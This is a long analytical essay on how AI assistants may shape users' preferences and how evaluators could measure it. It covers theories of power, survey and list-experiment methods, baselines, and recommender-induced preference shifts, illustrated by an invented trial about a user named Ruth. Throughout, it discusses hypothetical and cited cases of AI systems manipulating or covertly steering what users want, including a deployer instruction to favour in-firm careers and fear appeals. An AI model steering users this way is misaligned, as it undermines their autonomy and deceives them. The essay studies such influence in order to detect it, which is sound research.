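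Lukes and Haglund (2005) reply in *Power and Luck* that an outcome that keeps favouring the same people is unlikely to be chance. Businesses constrain politicians just by operating, because governments depend on the economy for votes. Difficulties in organising can also have causes. American workers find it hard to form unions partly because the law does little to protect them from dismissal and penalises employers only mildly for breaking it. Lukes and Haglund are surely right that an explanation should not stop at "they failed to organise". But this is only a reason to look for power behind the failure, which a researcher still has to find.

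The philosopher Jon Elster raised a difficulty closer to preference shaping. People sometimes stop wanting what they cannot have, like the fox in the fable who decided the grapes were sour, and Elster thought this happens inside the mind without any ruler arranging it. Lukes answers that power can shape desires without being deliberate. Both could be right about Ruth. If the assistant never mentions the salaried route, she may come to think of teaching as out of reach and then lose interest in it. That change would happen inside her own mind, but the assistant's omission would have triggered it.

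Whether anyone is responsible is a further question. Peter Morriss, another philosopher of power, pointed out that the way a society is arranged can leave people powerless without putting them in anyone's power. Lukes gives the example of a city where ordinary people cannot afford decent housing because of the separate decisions of buyers, lenders, developers and planners. He agrees that nobody may have intended this, but holds politicians and others in strategic positions responsible if they could fix it and do not.

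He applies a similar standard to ignorance. A drug company that sells a dangerous medicine exercises power over its customers even if its scientists did not know of the danger, as long as they could have found out. Cigarette companies did not exercise that power before anyone suspected that smoking was harmful. By this standard, a developer whose assistant shifts users' wants by accident would still exercise power over them if a feasible test would have revealed the shift.

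### Two demands on an AI evaluation

An evaluator who accepts this view has to provide evidence of what users would have wanted without the system and identify what the system did to change their wants.

She has stronger evidence for the counterfactual than Crenson got from comparing Gary with East Chicago, because the invented trial randomly assigned people who hoped to change jobs either to receive the assistant or to join a control group. But Crenson could count laws, whereas she has to find out what people want, which includes distinguishing users who learned new facts from users whose goals changed.

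The five-point gap between the groups does not show what caused it. After reading the conversations, the evaluator might suspect that the cause is the assistant's habit of treating a secure salary as the mark of a sensible life. She could then repeat the trial with an extra group, whose assistant lacks the habit but gives the same facts and mentions the same options. If the share of people who lose the wish to move is about the same in that group as in the control group, the habit is probably the mechanism. If the share is the same as among the original assistant's users, she was wrong about the habit and would still need to find out how the assistant changed people's minds.

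## The view that there is no unshaped want to compare with

Ruth's wish to become a teacher had its own causes. Her mother may have taught, or she may have grown up among people who admired useful work and thought payroll dull. Those causes would remain if we took the assistant away. If we removed them too, we would face Bradshaw's objection to Lukes, that it is unclear who would be left to have preferences. Some political theorists and psychologists go further and think it is a mistake to look for a want that nothing has shaped.

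### Power without a face

The political theorist Clarissa Hayward thinks the trouble began with Dahl's question about how A has power over B. In *De-facing power* (2000), she observes that later theorists challenged nearly every part of his answer, but hardly any asked whether it was the best question. Dahl's question encourages us to see power as an instrument that powerful people use on others, who would have acted freely if left alone. In her 1998 dissertation of the same name, Hayward rejects this idea of freedom as "independent or authentic" action. She describes power instead as a network of boundaries, such as laws, norms, social identities and institutions, that limit what everyone can do, including the people at the top. She developed the idea by studying two American schools, one in a city and one in a rich suburb.

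These boundaries also affect what people want. In *On structural power* (2018), Hayward argues that norms built into institutions create incentives, which people then internalise as motives. She gives an example in *Nobody to Shoot?*, her written dialogue with fellow theorist Lukes. From the New Deal until the early 1960s, the US Federal Housing Administration insured the mortgages on nearly a third of new American housing. Less than 2 per cent of those mortgages went to African-Americans, and the agency guaranteed loans to white families only if they bought in racially exclusive neighbourhoods.

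Dahl's question suits the early years of this programme, when identifiable officials helped one group and harmed another. But the programme also gave white families new interests in owning a home and protecting its value. By 2008 no federal agency discriminated in this way, yet homeowners who pursued those interests still helped keep housing unequal. It would be hard to say what one of these homeowners would want if the programme had never existed, since she might have grown up in another town. Hayward would ask whether the present arrangement limits some people's freedom and whether anyone could change it.

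### Preferences that people construct as they go

Psychologists have reached a similar view by studying choices. Kanwal and Tran draw on this research to claim that people have several layers of preference at once, that those preferences change over time, and that people construct them by interacting with their surroundings.

Some changes in what people want come with age, as adolescents care more than older people about novelty and their friends' approval. Other changes take minutes, as when hunger makes someone less patient. People choosing between a small reward and a larger, later one also plan to wait for the larger one while both are far off, then choose the smaller one once it is close, although they have learned nothing new.

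Choosing can itself change a preference, since people often come to value the option they picked more and the one they rejected less. Kanwal and Tran report that this happens mostly when the original preference was weak or uncertain. So Ruth might have grown to like payroll more just by working in it for another six months, even without the assistant.

The way a researcher asks about a preference can also affect the answer. In experiments by Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, people were more likely to favour a medical treatment when they heard how many patients survived than when they heard how many died, though the figures were equivalent. Stated preferences can also depend on whether people choose between options, rate them or put a price on them. Kanwal and Tran conclude that measuring a preference already intervenes in it. For example, an evaluator who asks Ruth in January whether she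 wants to teach may turn a vague restlessness into a plan.

This research is strong evidence against the idea that people carry a complete list of wants that a good enough questionnaire could record, but it does not show that people make up every want on the spot. Kanwal and Tran describe abstract values as relatively persistent, and a wish Ruth had held for ten years would probably stay the same if the question were worded differently.

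### What is left of the control group

If nobody has unshaped wants, the control group in the invented trial doesn't have them either. Its members are influenced by bosses, spouses and television. The trial still works if they differ from the assistant's users only in not having the assistant, much as a fertiliser trial can use fields that people have farmed for centuries. The five-point gap is still the assistant's effect on people who were also under many other influences. Kanwal and Tran rely on this kind of comparison too, since they propose limiting how far and how fast a system may move people's preferences away from a baseline.

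On this view, the evaluator can no longer treat the control group's wants as the correct ones. Perhaps more of its members still want to teach because the government ran a recruitment campaign that spring.

### Whether anyone has to hold the power

Hayward and Lukes agree that people can exercise power without intending to, but they disagree about cases where nobody identifiable seems responsible. Lukes holds politicians responsible for a housing shortage they could relieve. Hayward replies that an official who bans blocks of flats in a suburb is also under pressure. The official answers to current residents, not to the people who would need to rent there, and has to compete with neighbouring towns for investment and wealthy residents. Anyone who replaced the official would face the same pressures.

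Lukes answers that reformers can study and attack such constraints without calling them power. He thinks an agent has power only if it could have acted otherwise. He also fears that talk of structures gives the powerful an excuse. After Hurricane Katrina flooded New Orleans in 2005, Pentagon officials defended the slow federal response by pointing to the constitution, under which state and local officials respond first. But Warren Evans, a Michigan sheriff, ignored his governor's plea to wait for a formal request before sending help. A sheriff sending supplies and a Pentagon sending combat troops face different legal limits, so the comparison does not show that the officials were free to act. Lukes accepts that where an agent's power ends and structure begins is a matter of judgement.

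Hayward grants that blaming the system can protect guilty people. But she thinks looking only for culprits creates a similar problem, because people can then defend an inequality by saying that nobody planned it. Following the philosopher Iris Young, she argues that everyone who contributes to such an outcome shares a political responsibility to understand and change it, even if nobody is at fault.

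The dialogue takes its title from John Steinbeck's novel *The Grapes of Wrath*, in which a tenant farmer wants to shoot whoever is destroying his home. The tractor driver says he has orders from the bank, and the bank has orders from the East. If Ruth wanted to complain about her assistant, she might find a similar chain, from the firm that supplied it, to the company that trained the model, to the thousands of strangers whose writing went into the training data.

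### Lukes on machines and algorithms

Lukes returned to the question in a 2025 preface to his book, which the magazine Circus Bazaar published. He writes that we attribute social and political power to individual or collective agents, not to structures, machines or algorithms. He declines to judge how AI will affect power while the changes are still under way, but he does say that it empowers people who have the expertise to use it over people who don't.

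Lukes supports his view of machines with an argument by Henry Farrell, Alison Gopnik and colleagues, who describe large AI models as a cultural and social technology, comparable to printing, markets or bureaucracies. They argue that the models reorganise information that people produced, and lack the human capacity to develop new goals and act on them. Lukes adds that the models cannot stand back and tell what is moral from what is merely customary. People will keep disputing both claims as the systems change. His point about responsibility is less open to dispute, because we hold the powerful to account, and at present a court can fine or a regulator can question a company, not an AI system.

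If Lukes is right, a finding of preference shaping is about the developer, which trained the model, or the deployer, which put it in front of users. Suppose Ruth's employer supplied her assistant and told it to speak well of careers inside the firm. An evaluator could run the trial with and without that instruction. If removing it eliminated the gap between users and the control group, the employer would be most responsible. If the gap stayed the same, the evaluator would look to the developer. Kanwal and Tran's mathematical sketch allows a related distinction, using one symbol for the AI system's actions and another for how designers and institutions set up the interaction, so that an analyst can attribute changes in preference to one or the other.

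Other writers think Lukes's line between agents and machines is too sharp. Bahrami (2025) applies the three views of power to AI. He agrees that AI is not an agent, but argues that it has an "agential quality" that comes partly from how people use it and partly from the relative autonomy of its algorithms. In his account, influential people can use AI to spread stories that make their position look natural, but the resulting dominance is unstable and does not automatically benefit them. This departs from Lukes's assumption in the preface that power advances the interests of those who hold it. Bahrami presents his proposal for how to think about AI as a starting point for research.

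*The Ethics of Generative AI* (2025) raises the further question of whether terms such as persuasion and manipulation can apply to a system's outputs when no human user intended the influence. One way to answer yes is the indifference view, which *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation* (2025) extends to automated systems. On this view, an influence is manipulative if it aims to be effective and its form isn't explained by the aim of revealing reasons to the other person. The appeals to fear that Akbulut and colleagues instructed a model to use would probably count as manipulative, while purely accidental influence would not.

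*Elicitory Structural Power and Agential Power* (2025) departs further from Lukes by defending a kind of structural power that does not operate through anyone's intentional actions. For an evaluator, this disagreement mostly affects whom to name in the report, since the gap between the groups is the same size whoever is responsible. The disagreement matters more when the effect was an accident. If no feasible test would have revealed the effect, Lukes has nobody to hold responsible, while Hayward could still ask who is in a position to change the system.

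### From whether wants changed to whether the change was legitimate

People who think influence is everywhere still need some way to object to brainwashing. The French philosopher Michel Foucault, who inspired much of this tradition, wrote that power produces the people it governs and that no part of society lies outside it. Lukes thinks Foucault's later writings reduce this to the commonplace that societies socialise their members, without settling which kinds of socialisation amount to domination. Dews, in *Power and Subjectivity in Foucault*, goes further, arguing that unless a radical theory explains what power represses, relations of power stop looking objectionable. Freyenhagen (2026), in *A minimum of domination*, replies that Foucault did have a standard: keeping domination to a minimum. Foucault used "domination" for relations so fixed and lopsided that the weaker side has hardly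 any freedom left.

Writers on AI similarly assume that AI systems will change what people want, and ask which changes are acceptable. Franklin and colleagues distinguish preference change in general from permissible preference change and from outright manipulation. To tell them apart, they rely partly on what they call preference-change preferences, which concern how a person's wants come about. Someone might be glad to acquire a taste for opera by going to performances but appalled to acquire it through hypnosis.

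Several writers have proposed standards for judging influence. The philosopher Ben Colburn objects to subliminal influence because it leaves people with preferences whose origin they cannot correctly understand, but he accepts learning and deliberate work on one's own character. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein calls an influence manipulative if it fails to engage people's capacity for reflective choice. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) similarly distinguishes manipulation, which works without a person's full awareness or understanding, from rational persuasion, which uses honest arguments so that she authentically endorses her new beliefs. Requiring authentic endorsement brings back some of the difficulty that Hayward wanted to escape.

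In *Premise one* (2023), Nora Ammann begins a series of essays from the claim that human values are malleable. She then argues that the legitimacy of a change in someone's values depends on how far the person determines it herself and can slow, stop or redirect it. In each of her examples, someone comes to love jazz. One man suspects he is missing something and keeps going to concerts until he enjoys them. A woman joins a cult that venerates jazz and uses drugs and psychological pressure to instil a love of it. The first change looks legitimate and the second does not, although both people now want the same thing. A third person picks up the taste from a recommender system, and Ammann finds that case ambiguous.

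She also thinks AI can do wrong by preventing change. According to *Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment*, AI systems should neither cause illegitimate changes in values nor prevent legitimate ones. If an assistant kept offering Ruth whatever matched her wishes in January, she might never have the second thoughts that led some of the control group to change their minds. An evaluation that penalised only drift would give that assistant a perfect score.

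### Who decides what is legitimate

A critic can object that this only moves the dispute to the word "legitimate". Two evaluators might agree on everything that happened to Ruth, including how often the assistant praised secure salaries, and still disagree about whether its influence was legitimate. A larger sample would not settle the matter if one evaluator thinks Ruth was an adult who could have closed the program at any time, and the other thinks she had no real chance to resist the pattern because she never noticed it.

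Kanwal and Tran concede much of this. They write that a model in which preferences can change cannot determine what a well-behaved system should do unless somebody specifies which changes count as improvements. Leaving people's wants to develop as they otherwise would is not safe either, because those wants may involve addiction or discrimination. But they reply that every designer makes such commitments anyway, and that stating them lets others examine them.

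Ammann can reply that judging the process is easier than judging the result. Evaluators who disagree about whether Ruth should teach could still agree that nobody should steer her by a secret instruction. This narrows the dispute considerably, though it leaves hard cases such as upbringing. Children can hardly stop or redirect how they are raised, but few people would call every upbringing illegitimate. Ammann describes her account as provisional and names parenting and education as areas where she wants to test it.

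Franklin and colleagues would rely partly on people's own views about how their preferences may change. The evaluator then doesn't have to impose her own views, but people's views have also been shaped by something, and a persuasive assistant could change them. Asking what Ruth would want after calm reflection with full information doesn't help either. Franklin and colleagues point out that this assumes she trusts her calm self most, but some people feel that their true preferences emerge in emotional moments.

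Hayward (2000) argues in *Power and freedom* that although all relations involve power, they are not all equivalent, and offers a political standard for comparing them based on how far people can help to shape the relations they live under. For an AI system, that might mean asking whether users can find out how it handles questions about careers and have a say in changing this. An evaluator could check this, although people would still disagree about how much say is enough.

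The standards give the same result in the crudest cases, such as the cult, but differ in subtler ones. Suppose the assistant's habit of praising secure salaries was an accident of training that nobody had noticed. By Colburn's standard, the change in Ruth is objectionable because she cannot correctly understand why she came to care so much about security, but on the indifference view it was not manipulation.

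## Whether a want can be measured apart from actions, beliefs and survey answers

An evaluator has to establish that Ruth's wants changed before asking whether the change was legitimate. The evaluator can observe what Ruth chooses, says and pays for, but each of these is evidence of a want only under some assumption. This is a problem of construct validity, the degree to which an instrument measures what its users say it measures. A questionnaire about wants can't be checked the way a thermometer can be checked in boiling water, because nobody has a sample of known wants to test it on.

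### What each instrument observes

Economists traditionally infer preferences from choices. An evaluator could count Ruth's applications for teaching posts, but she would have to assume that Ruth knew about the posts, knew roughly what they involved and was free to apply. *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms* (2026) makes the same point about clicks and views, which show what users do but not necessarily what they want. Some economists would reject this distinction between doing and wanting. *Preference Identification* (2018) describes one camp that thinks people consult a preference inside them when they choose, and another that thinks preferences are just choices. An evaluator from the second camp can still study preference shaping, but she would define it as a change in what people choose when the facts and the options stay the same.

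Ratings are easier to collect. Ruth could rate from one to ten how much she would like to teach. Comparing her ratings from January and July assumes that she knows how much she wants to, answers honestly and uses the scale the same way both times. If she has simply become more cheerful, all her ratings may rise even though she would make the same choices as before.

Rankings and trade-off tasks require people to compare options. Ruth could rank five jobs, which would show her order of preference but not how much she prefers one job to the next. Or she could choose between pairs of invented jobs that differ in pay, security and usefulness, and the evaluator could work out how much pay she would give up for a more useful job. The evaluator would have to assume that Ruth considers only the listed features.

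Researchers can also turn ratings into something like a ranking. *Deflecting the Value Compass* (Rahman, Sadek and Desai, 2026) tested whether a short chat with an AI model shifts people's values. Participants read brief portraits of people who care about different things and rated from one to six how similar each person was to them. The researchers subtracted each participant's average rating from their scores to get the relative importance of each value. This adjusts for people who rate everything highly, but it can mislead. After the chats, the adjusted score for concern for others fell, mainly because participants' average rating had risen. The unadjusted score hardly changed, so participants had not reported a comparable loss of concern for others.

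Willingness to pay puts wants into a common unit. The evaluator could ask how much salary Ruth would give up to teach. But her answer also depends on how much money she has, so a pay rise in spring could increase the sum even if she wanted to teach no more than before. People may also offer more when the money is imaginary.

A weekly diary would show roughly when Ruth's wishes changed, and the evaluator could compare the dates with her conversations, but this would not show what caused the changes. *The Boundaries of Automation* (2026) lists things that can look like goals shaped by an AI system, including unstable preferences, goals the person had never fully put into words, and ordinary changes of mind. People in the control group would therefore have to keep diaries too.

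Finally, the evaluator could ask about meta-preferences, which are preferences about one's own preferences. Franklin and colleagues give the example of people who have racist instincts but wish they didn't. If Ruth cares more about security in July but wishes she didn't, something may have gone wrong. If she is glad about the change, the assistant may have shaped that opinion too. It would therefore help to have asked her in January what sort of person she hoped to become.

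### One change in choices, two explanations

Suppose Ruth scores jobs on usefulness and income, each out of ten, and picks the job with the higher weighted average. Payroll gets 4 for usefulness and 7 for income. Teaching gets 7 for usefulness, and in January she believes it deserves 5 for income.

| | Weight on usefulness | Weight on income | Believed income from teaching | Payroll's total | Teaching's total | Her choice |
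|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| January | 0.5 | 0.5 | 5 | 5.5 | 6.0 | Teaching |
| July, if her goal changed | 0.2 | 0.8 | 5 | 6.4 | 5.4 | Payroll |
| July, if her belief changed | 0.5 | 0.5 | 3 | 5.5 | 5.0 | Payroll |

Ruth's choices alone are not enough to tell the two July rows apart. The evaluator can hold information fixed by giving Ruth reliable figures that put teaching's income back at 5, then asking her to choose again. She returns to teaching if only her belief had changed, but not if her goal had. Or the evaluator can measure her belief as well as her choices, by asking what she thinks teachers earn.

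The economist Charles Manski recommends the second method. *Measuring Expectations* (Manski, 2004) argues that choices alone cannot reveal how people decide when they lack full information, because different pairs of preferences and beliefs can produce the same choice. His example is the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to divide a sum of money and both get nothing if the other refuses. Proposers often offer half. Experimenters had taken this as evidence that people like fairness, but a purely selfish proposer might do the same. Suppose he has $100 to divide and thinks that an offer of $25 has a one in three chance of being accepted, while an offer of $50 is certain to be accepted. The low offer would bring him $25 on average and the even split $50, so he offers half. Manski works through six types of proposer, combining two sets of preferences with three sets of beliefs,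 and four of the six offer an even split.

Both methods have limits. Ruth may not trust the evaluator's figures. Weber points out in *Commentary on "Analysis of Choice Expectations in Incomplete Scenarios"* that any scenario a researcher describes will be incomplete. If the scenario gives the salary but leaves out the pupils' behaviour, Ruth will fill that in herself, and the assistant may have influenced what she imagines. Neither holding beliefs fixed nor asking about them covers beliefs the evaluator hasn't thought of.

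More generally, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, treat behaviour as the product of two hidden things, what a person wants and how she turns wants into actions. They prove that any behaviour is compatible with any set of wants, given a suitable account of how the person plans. Ruth may stay in payroll because she wants to and acts sensibly, or because she wants to teach and is very bad at getting what she wants. Knowing everything about her behaviour would not settle which is true, and neither would favouring the simplest explanation, since the theory that someone wants the exact opposite of what we suppose, and always acts against her wants, is about as simple as the ordinary one.

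Nobody believes the perverse theory about Ruth, but Armstrong and Mindermann argue that we reject it because of assumptions about people that we did not get from observation. Asking Ruth what she wants doesn't solve the problem, because speaking is behaviour too, and we have to assume that she is trying to tell the truth. Similarly, when the computer scientist Micah Carroll and colleagues estimate the hidden preferences of people who use recommender systems, they have to assume something about how preferences produce clicks. A trial needs weaker assumptions. If people in both groups turn wants into actions in the same imperfect way, the imperfection is unlikely to explain a difference between the groups. But this would fail if the assistant also changed how people make decisions, for example by making them more impulsive.

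### Asking people whether they changed

Asking users whether the assistant changed what they want would be much easier. Pollsters often ask questions like this. Before Alabama's 2017 US Senate election, one firm asked voters whether allegations of sexual misconduct against the Republican candidate, Roy Moore, made them more or less likely to support him. Twenty-nine per cent said "more likely". Among evangelical Christians, more people said "more likely" than "less likely".

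Graham and Coppock (2020) suggest in *Asking About Attitude Change* that these voters meant they supported Moore anyway. When a survey asks people how their attitude changed, many report their current attitude instead. To test this, they let a random selection of respondents state their level of support before answering the question about change. This cut the share who reported any change by ten percentage points, which suggests that some people had been using the change question to state their current attitude.

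Graham and Coppock propose a different pair of questions, which they call the counterfactual format. Respondents first state their present view, then say how they would have answered if they had not known a certain piece of information. The difference between the two answers is the estimated effect of that information.

To check this format, the researchers chose ten pieces of political information that few respondents would have seen before. One randomly assigned group answered the usual question about change. A second group took part in an ordinary experiment, in which some people saw the information, others did not, and everyone stated a view. Comparing those views gives an unbiased estimate of the information's average effect. Everyone in the second group then guessed how they would have answered in the other condition.

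One item was an accusation of sexual harassment against Tony Cornish, a Republican state legislator in Minnesota. When asked how the accusation changed their support for him, 87 per cent of Democrats said that it made them less likely to support him, and 57 per cent of Republicans said that it made no difference. In the experiment, however, the accusation had almost no effect on Democrats, who presumably had little support to withdraw, and lowered Republicans' support by two points on a seven-point scale. The counterfactual format correctly showed a larger fall among Republicans, but it overestimated the fall among Democrats, at half a point, and underestimated the fall among Republicans, at one point.

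With ten items and two parties, there were 20 such comparisons. The question about change gave an effect in the opposite direction from the experiment in 12 of them. The counterfactual format did so in three, all cases where the effect was too small to distinguish from zero. But the counterfactual estimate differed significantly from the experimental one in six of the 20. Graham and Coppock therefore describe their format as a measure of what people believe about an effect, not of the effect itself.

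That limit matters a great deal for AI systems, because people may not notice what influenced them. Respondents in these surveys knew which piece of information to imagine away, but Ruth never noticed that the assistant treated a secure salary as the mark of a sensible life, so she cannot imagine that influence away. An evaluator could ask her to imagine that she had never used the assistant, but if she thinks it only helped with facts, she will probably say that she would feel the same. Rahman and colleagues cite an experiment in which people wrote with a biased AI model and their attitudes shifted toward the model's bias, although most were unaware of the influence. Memory is not much help either, because people tend to remember their past attitudes as closer to their present ones than they were.

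So the format cannot replace a control group when the influence goes unnoticed, but with one it can help estimate how much influence users missed. Suppose that 40 per cent of users in the invented trial lost the wish to change jobs, and that their guesses imply 39 per cent would have lost it without the assistant. Users would then be aware of only one of the five percentage points caused by the assistant. The other four would be an estimate of the influence they missed as a group.

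### When people hide what they want

Ruth may also know that she wants to leave but say that she is content. James Scott thought that subordinate people often pretend to consent, and he called what they say among themselves the "hidden transcript". The economist Timur Kuran called misrepresenting a want under social pressure "preference falsification". In *Private Truths, Public Lies* (1995), he used the idea to explain why the fall of communism in Eastern Europe surprised almost everyone. Many citizens who disliked their governments had pretended to support them, so each underestimated how many others felt the same.

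Kuran also described how pretence can change what people really want. If parents who dislike an institution never criticise it aloud, their children hear only praise for it and may grow up to support it sincerely. An evaluator who interviewed both generations would find hidden wants in the parents but might find none in the children.

Researchers can look for hidden wants with a list experiment. They randomly divide people into two groups and ask everyone how many statements on a list are true of them, but not which ones. One group gets four harmless statements, and the other gets the same four plus a sensitive one, such as "I would leave my job if I could." If the first group's average is 2.1 and the second's is 2.5, about 40 per cent of people would leave. If only 25 per cent admit this when asked directly, about 15 per cent are concealing it. A person's count reveals whether the sensitive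 statement is true of her only if she says that none or all of the five statements are.

In *When to Worry about Sensitivity Bias*, Blair, Coppock and Moor (2020) compared 30 years of list experiments with direct questions. The two methods' results usually differed by less than ten percentage points. There was almost no sign that people hid prejudice, but they did overstate their support for authoritarian regimes, roughly where Scott and Kuran would have expected misreporting. In Blair, Coppock and Moor's theory, people misreport when they have in mind somebody who could learn their answer, prefers a particular answer and could punish them for giving another. These conditions might all hold for Ruth if her employer supplied the assistant and ran the survey.

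List experiments are also imprecise. Suppose the evaluator used one on the 4,000 people in the invented trial, and their counts had a standard deviation of one statement. Her estimate of the assistant's effect would have a margin of error of about 12 percentage points, compared with about three for a direct question. She could not reliably detect a five-point effect with the list experiment.

Bursztyn, Haaland and colleagues (2025), in *The Social Desirability Atlas*, are more worried about false answers than Blair and colleagues are. They compared what people said with records of what they had done, and in one study of businesses in Uganda, 85 per cent of tax evaders denied evading tax. They also report that list experiments sometimes fail because the format confuses people or alerts them that the topic is sensitive. The disagreement may partly come from the subject matter, since tax evasion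 is a crime and most political opinions are not. Records can expose a false answer about tax, but they can't be used to check Ruth's answers about what she wants, because no record of that exists.

They also point out that anonymity does not stop people from giving answers that protect their self-image, and that the treatment in an experiment can change which answers seem acceptable. After six months with an assistant that treats a secure salary as sensible, Ruth may be embarrassed to admit that she still wants to teach. The gap between the groups would then partly measure what users are willing to say. The evaluator could offer everyone a paid day in a school and count who accepts. A choice with something at stake is harder to fake, but it would again depend on people's beliefs as well as their wants. A list experiment would also help, but only with wants that Ruth knows she has.

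### When asking changes the answer

As Kanwal and Tran argue, measuring a preference can alter it. Rahman and colleagues cite evidence that merely asking people to reflect on their values can shift the values they report. In their experiment, participants filled in a values questionnaire three times, with different portraits each time so that they could not repeat earlier answers from memory. The comparison group read a fixed text instead of having a conversation, yet its answers still drifted slightly in one direction over the three rounds. The questions may have contributed to this drift, as may the dilemmas that participants read before each round.

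If every group answers the same questions, an effect of this kind mostly cancels out, unless the questions change how the assistant affects people. Ruth might defend her plan to teach more stubbornly because she wrote it down in January, which would make the assistant's influence look weaker than it is. Or the question might prompt her to raise the plan with the assistant every week, giving it more chances to influence her. The evaluator can test for this by leaving out the January questions for a random half of each group. If the July gap between the groups is about the same in both halves, the questions probably did not change the assistant's effect much. The evaluator will have no January answers from the people who were not asked, but random assignment makes the groups similar on average.

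### What AI studies have measured

Few published experiments on AI influence measure wants separately from beliefs. Akbulut and colleagues did not separate the two, and much other work measures attitudes to a particular policy or verdicts on a moral dilemma. Such attitudes and verdicts can change because someone learned a fact, even if what they want stayed the same.

Some studies measure what people would choose. In one experiment in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), people talked briefly with a flattering, a neutral and a challenging version of an AI model and picked the one they most wanted to continue with. Their choices show which version they preferred but not whether their preferences had changed, because the researchers asked only afterward.

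Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, came closer to measuring a change in what people want. In two of their experiments, they asked people before and after a five-minute conversation whether they would rather share an emotional experience with an AI or with a human stranger. They also asked how supportive, non-judgemental, discreet and good at giving advice people thought each would be. People who had talked with an AI were more likely to choose one in future than those who had talked with a person, and the researchers describe this as a shift in preferences. But people also came to think that AI was more supportive and less judgemental than they had expected. Someone who had always wanted a kind listener may have learned that an AI could be one. The researchers asked how important each quality was to people before the conversation. Asking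 again afterwards would help to show whether people's priorities had changed as well as their beliefs.

The values questionnaire that Rahman and colleagues used probably comes closest to measuring wants. Its portraits describe what somebody cares about in life and do not mention the dilemma that participants had just discussed, so a new fact about the dilemma should not affect the answers much. Even so, the researchers distinguish the values active while someone makes a judgement from the deeper ordering of values, which usually changes over years. A chat about a job offer may make someone think about ambition for fifteen minutes without making them more ambitious. In this experiment, the shift had largely disappeared by the next task.

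## Baselines made by removing or replacing the AI system

An evaluator with a good measure of wants still has to decide what to compare them with. In another invented trial, people who hope to change jobs rate the strength of that wish from 1 to 10. In January, the average is 7 in all three groups. By July, it has fallen to 4 among people who used the assistant, 5 among people who had no AI, and 6 among people who saw a human careers adviser.

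The assistant's effect is therefore −3 if the evaluator compares users' wants with their earlier wants, −1 if she compares them with the wants of people who had no AI, and −2 if she compares them with the wants of the adviser's clients. All three figures are correct, but they measure different things. A developer who could choose the baseline after seeing the results would probably report −1.

| Users' wants compared with | Question the comparison answers |
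|---|---|
| Their own earlier wants | How much have these people changed, for whatever reason? |
| The wants of people with no AI | What difference does having the assistant make? |
| The wants of people who see random content | What difference does the system's selection of content make? |
| The wants of people who talk to the same assistant about something unrelated | What difference do conversations on this subject make, beyond the experience of talking to an AI? |
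| The wants of people who use another model | Which of the two systems moves people more? |
| The wants of people who see a human adviser | Does the assistant move people more than the help it might replace? |

### Earlier wants, and life without the assistant

People's earlier wants are the simplest baseline because they require no second group. They work well if those wants would otherwise have stayed the same, which depends on the want. *PRISM-X* (2026) showed 530 people their own descriptions, written about 22 months earlier, of how an AI model should behave, and 92 per cent agreed that these still represented their preferences. Some may have agreed partly because they were seeing their own words. *HorizonBench* (2026) found that preferences were less stable around major life events. In a 13-week study, 160 people rated six preferences related to an event they were planning, once before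 it and again two weeks later. After 17.5 per cent of the events, between two and five of the six preferences had moved by at least three points on a seven-point scale.

People who hope to change jobs are probably more like the second group. In the invented trial, the assistant's users lost three points, two of which they would have lost anyway. Researchers who study the side effects of AI agents have met the same problem. *SafeLife 1.0* (2019) points out that comparing the world with its starting state counts every natural change as a side effect.

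People in a comparison group that isn't given the assistant will do something else instead. Some will search the web or ask a friend, and some may use another company's assistant on their phones. The evaluator is then comparing the assistant's effect with the effects of these alternatives. If many people in the group use a similar assistant, the difference will look small.

It also matters whether the comparison group never had the system or had to give it up. Kanwal and Tran cite an experiment that found that removing people's access to Facebook before the 2018 US election reduced political polarisation. Because the participants already used Facebook, the experiment shows the effect of stopping, not what they would have been like if they had never joined. Similarly, if the evaluator took the assistant away from half its users in April, the July gap would show only the assistant's effect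 after April. If Ruth had already come to care more about security by then, so would people like her in the other half, and the comparison would not detect that change.

### Replacing the assistant with something else

An evaluator could have one group discuss their careers with the assistant and another discuss cooking with it. Both groups would spend the same time with an AI and get the same friendly attention, so the career conversations would probably explain any difference in their wish to change jobs. This comparison misleads if the assistant's influence extends across subjects. An assistant that treats a secure salary as the sensible choice might also praise thrift and planning when someone asks about cheap meals. The cooking group would then care more about security too, and the evaluator would underestimate the assistant's influence unless she also included a group that used no AI.

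Comparing two models helps a buyer choose between them. It can also help to find a cause, as in the earlier example where the evaluator removed the assistant's habit of praising secure salaries and changed nothing else. But two companies' products differ in many ways, so a gap between their users would not show which difference produced it. And if both products lower users' wish to change jobs by a point, the comparison will show no gap.

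A human adviser is a natural comparison when people would otherwise have gone to one. Kanwal and Tran suggest that in education the right standard may be a human tutor. But advisers also influence people. In the invented trial, the adviser's clients ended a point above the people with no AI, and the assistant's users ended a point below them. The figure of −2 therefore reflects both the assistant lowering the wish and the adviser raising it. If the adviser had worked for Ruth's employer and talked clients down to 4, this comparison would have put the assistant's effect at zero, even though the assistant would still have lowered the wish by a point compared with no AI.

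### Random content and natural preference shifts

Researchers can keep a recommender system running and remove only its selection of items. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) proposes that designers estimate how a new recommender would change users' preferences before deploying it, and compare those changes with ones they have some reason to trust.

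They would have liked to know how a person's preferences would develop if she could see and take in all the available content. Nobody can do that, so they used random content as an approximation and called the resulting changes "natural preference shifts". This baseline has no obvious equivalent for a chat assistant, because random answers to Ruth's questions would be useless to her.

Their model describes each item of content by a list of numbers, x, and a user's preferences at time t by a list of the same length, u_t. The value of an item to the user is the product of the two:

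value = u_t · x

In the simulation, each list stands for a direction on a circle. An item has a value of 1 if it points the same way as the user's preferences, 0 if it is at right angles to them, and −1 if it points the opposite way.

The model also needs an assumption about how preferences lead to choices:

P(user chooses x) ∝ (share of x in the feed) × e^(β u_t · x)

The user is more likely to choose an item if the feed contains a lot of it and if it suits her preferences. β sets how consistently she follows those preferences. Suppose half the feed has a value of 1 to her and the other half has a value of 0. She chooses from the better half 73 per cent of the time if β is 1, and 98 per cent of the time if β is 4.

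Carroll and colleagues then trained a neural network on records of what users had seen and chosen. At each step, the network estimates the user's preferences, and the choice formula turns that estimate into a prediction of her next choice. Training adjusts the network so that its predictions give higher probability to the choices users made.

To test a new recommender, the researchers let it pick a feed for a simulated user, and then they draw her choice from the network's prediction. They add the feed and the choice to her record and repeat. They average many runs to estimate how preferences would change. Another network estimates a user's initial preferences from her later choices, which lets the researchers estimate what she would have come to want if she had used a different recommender from the beginning.

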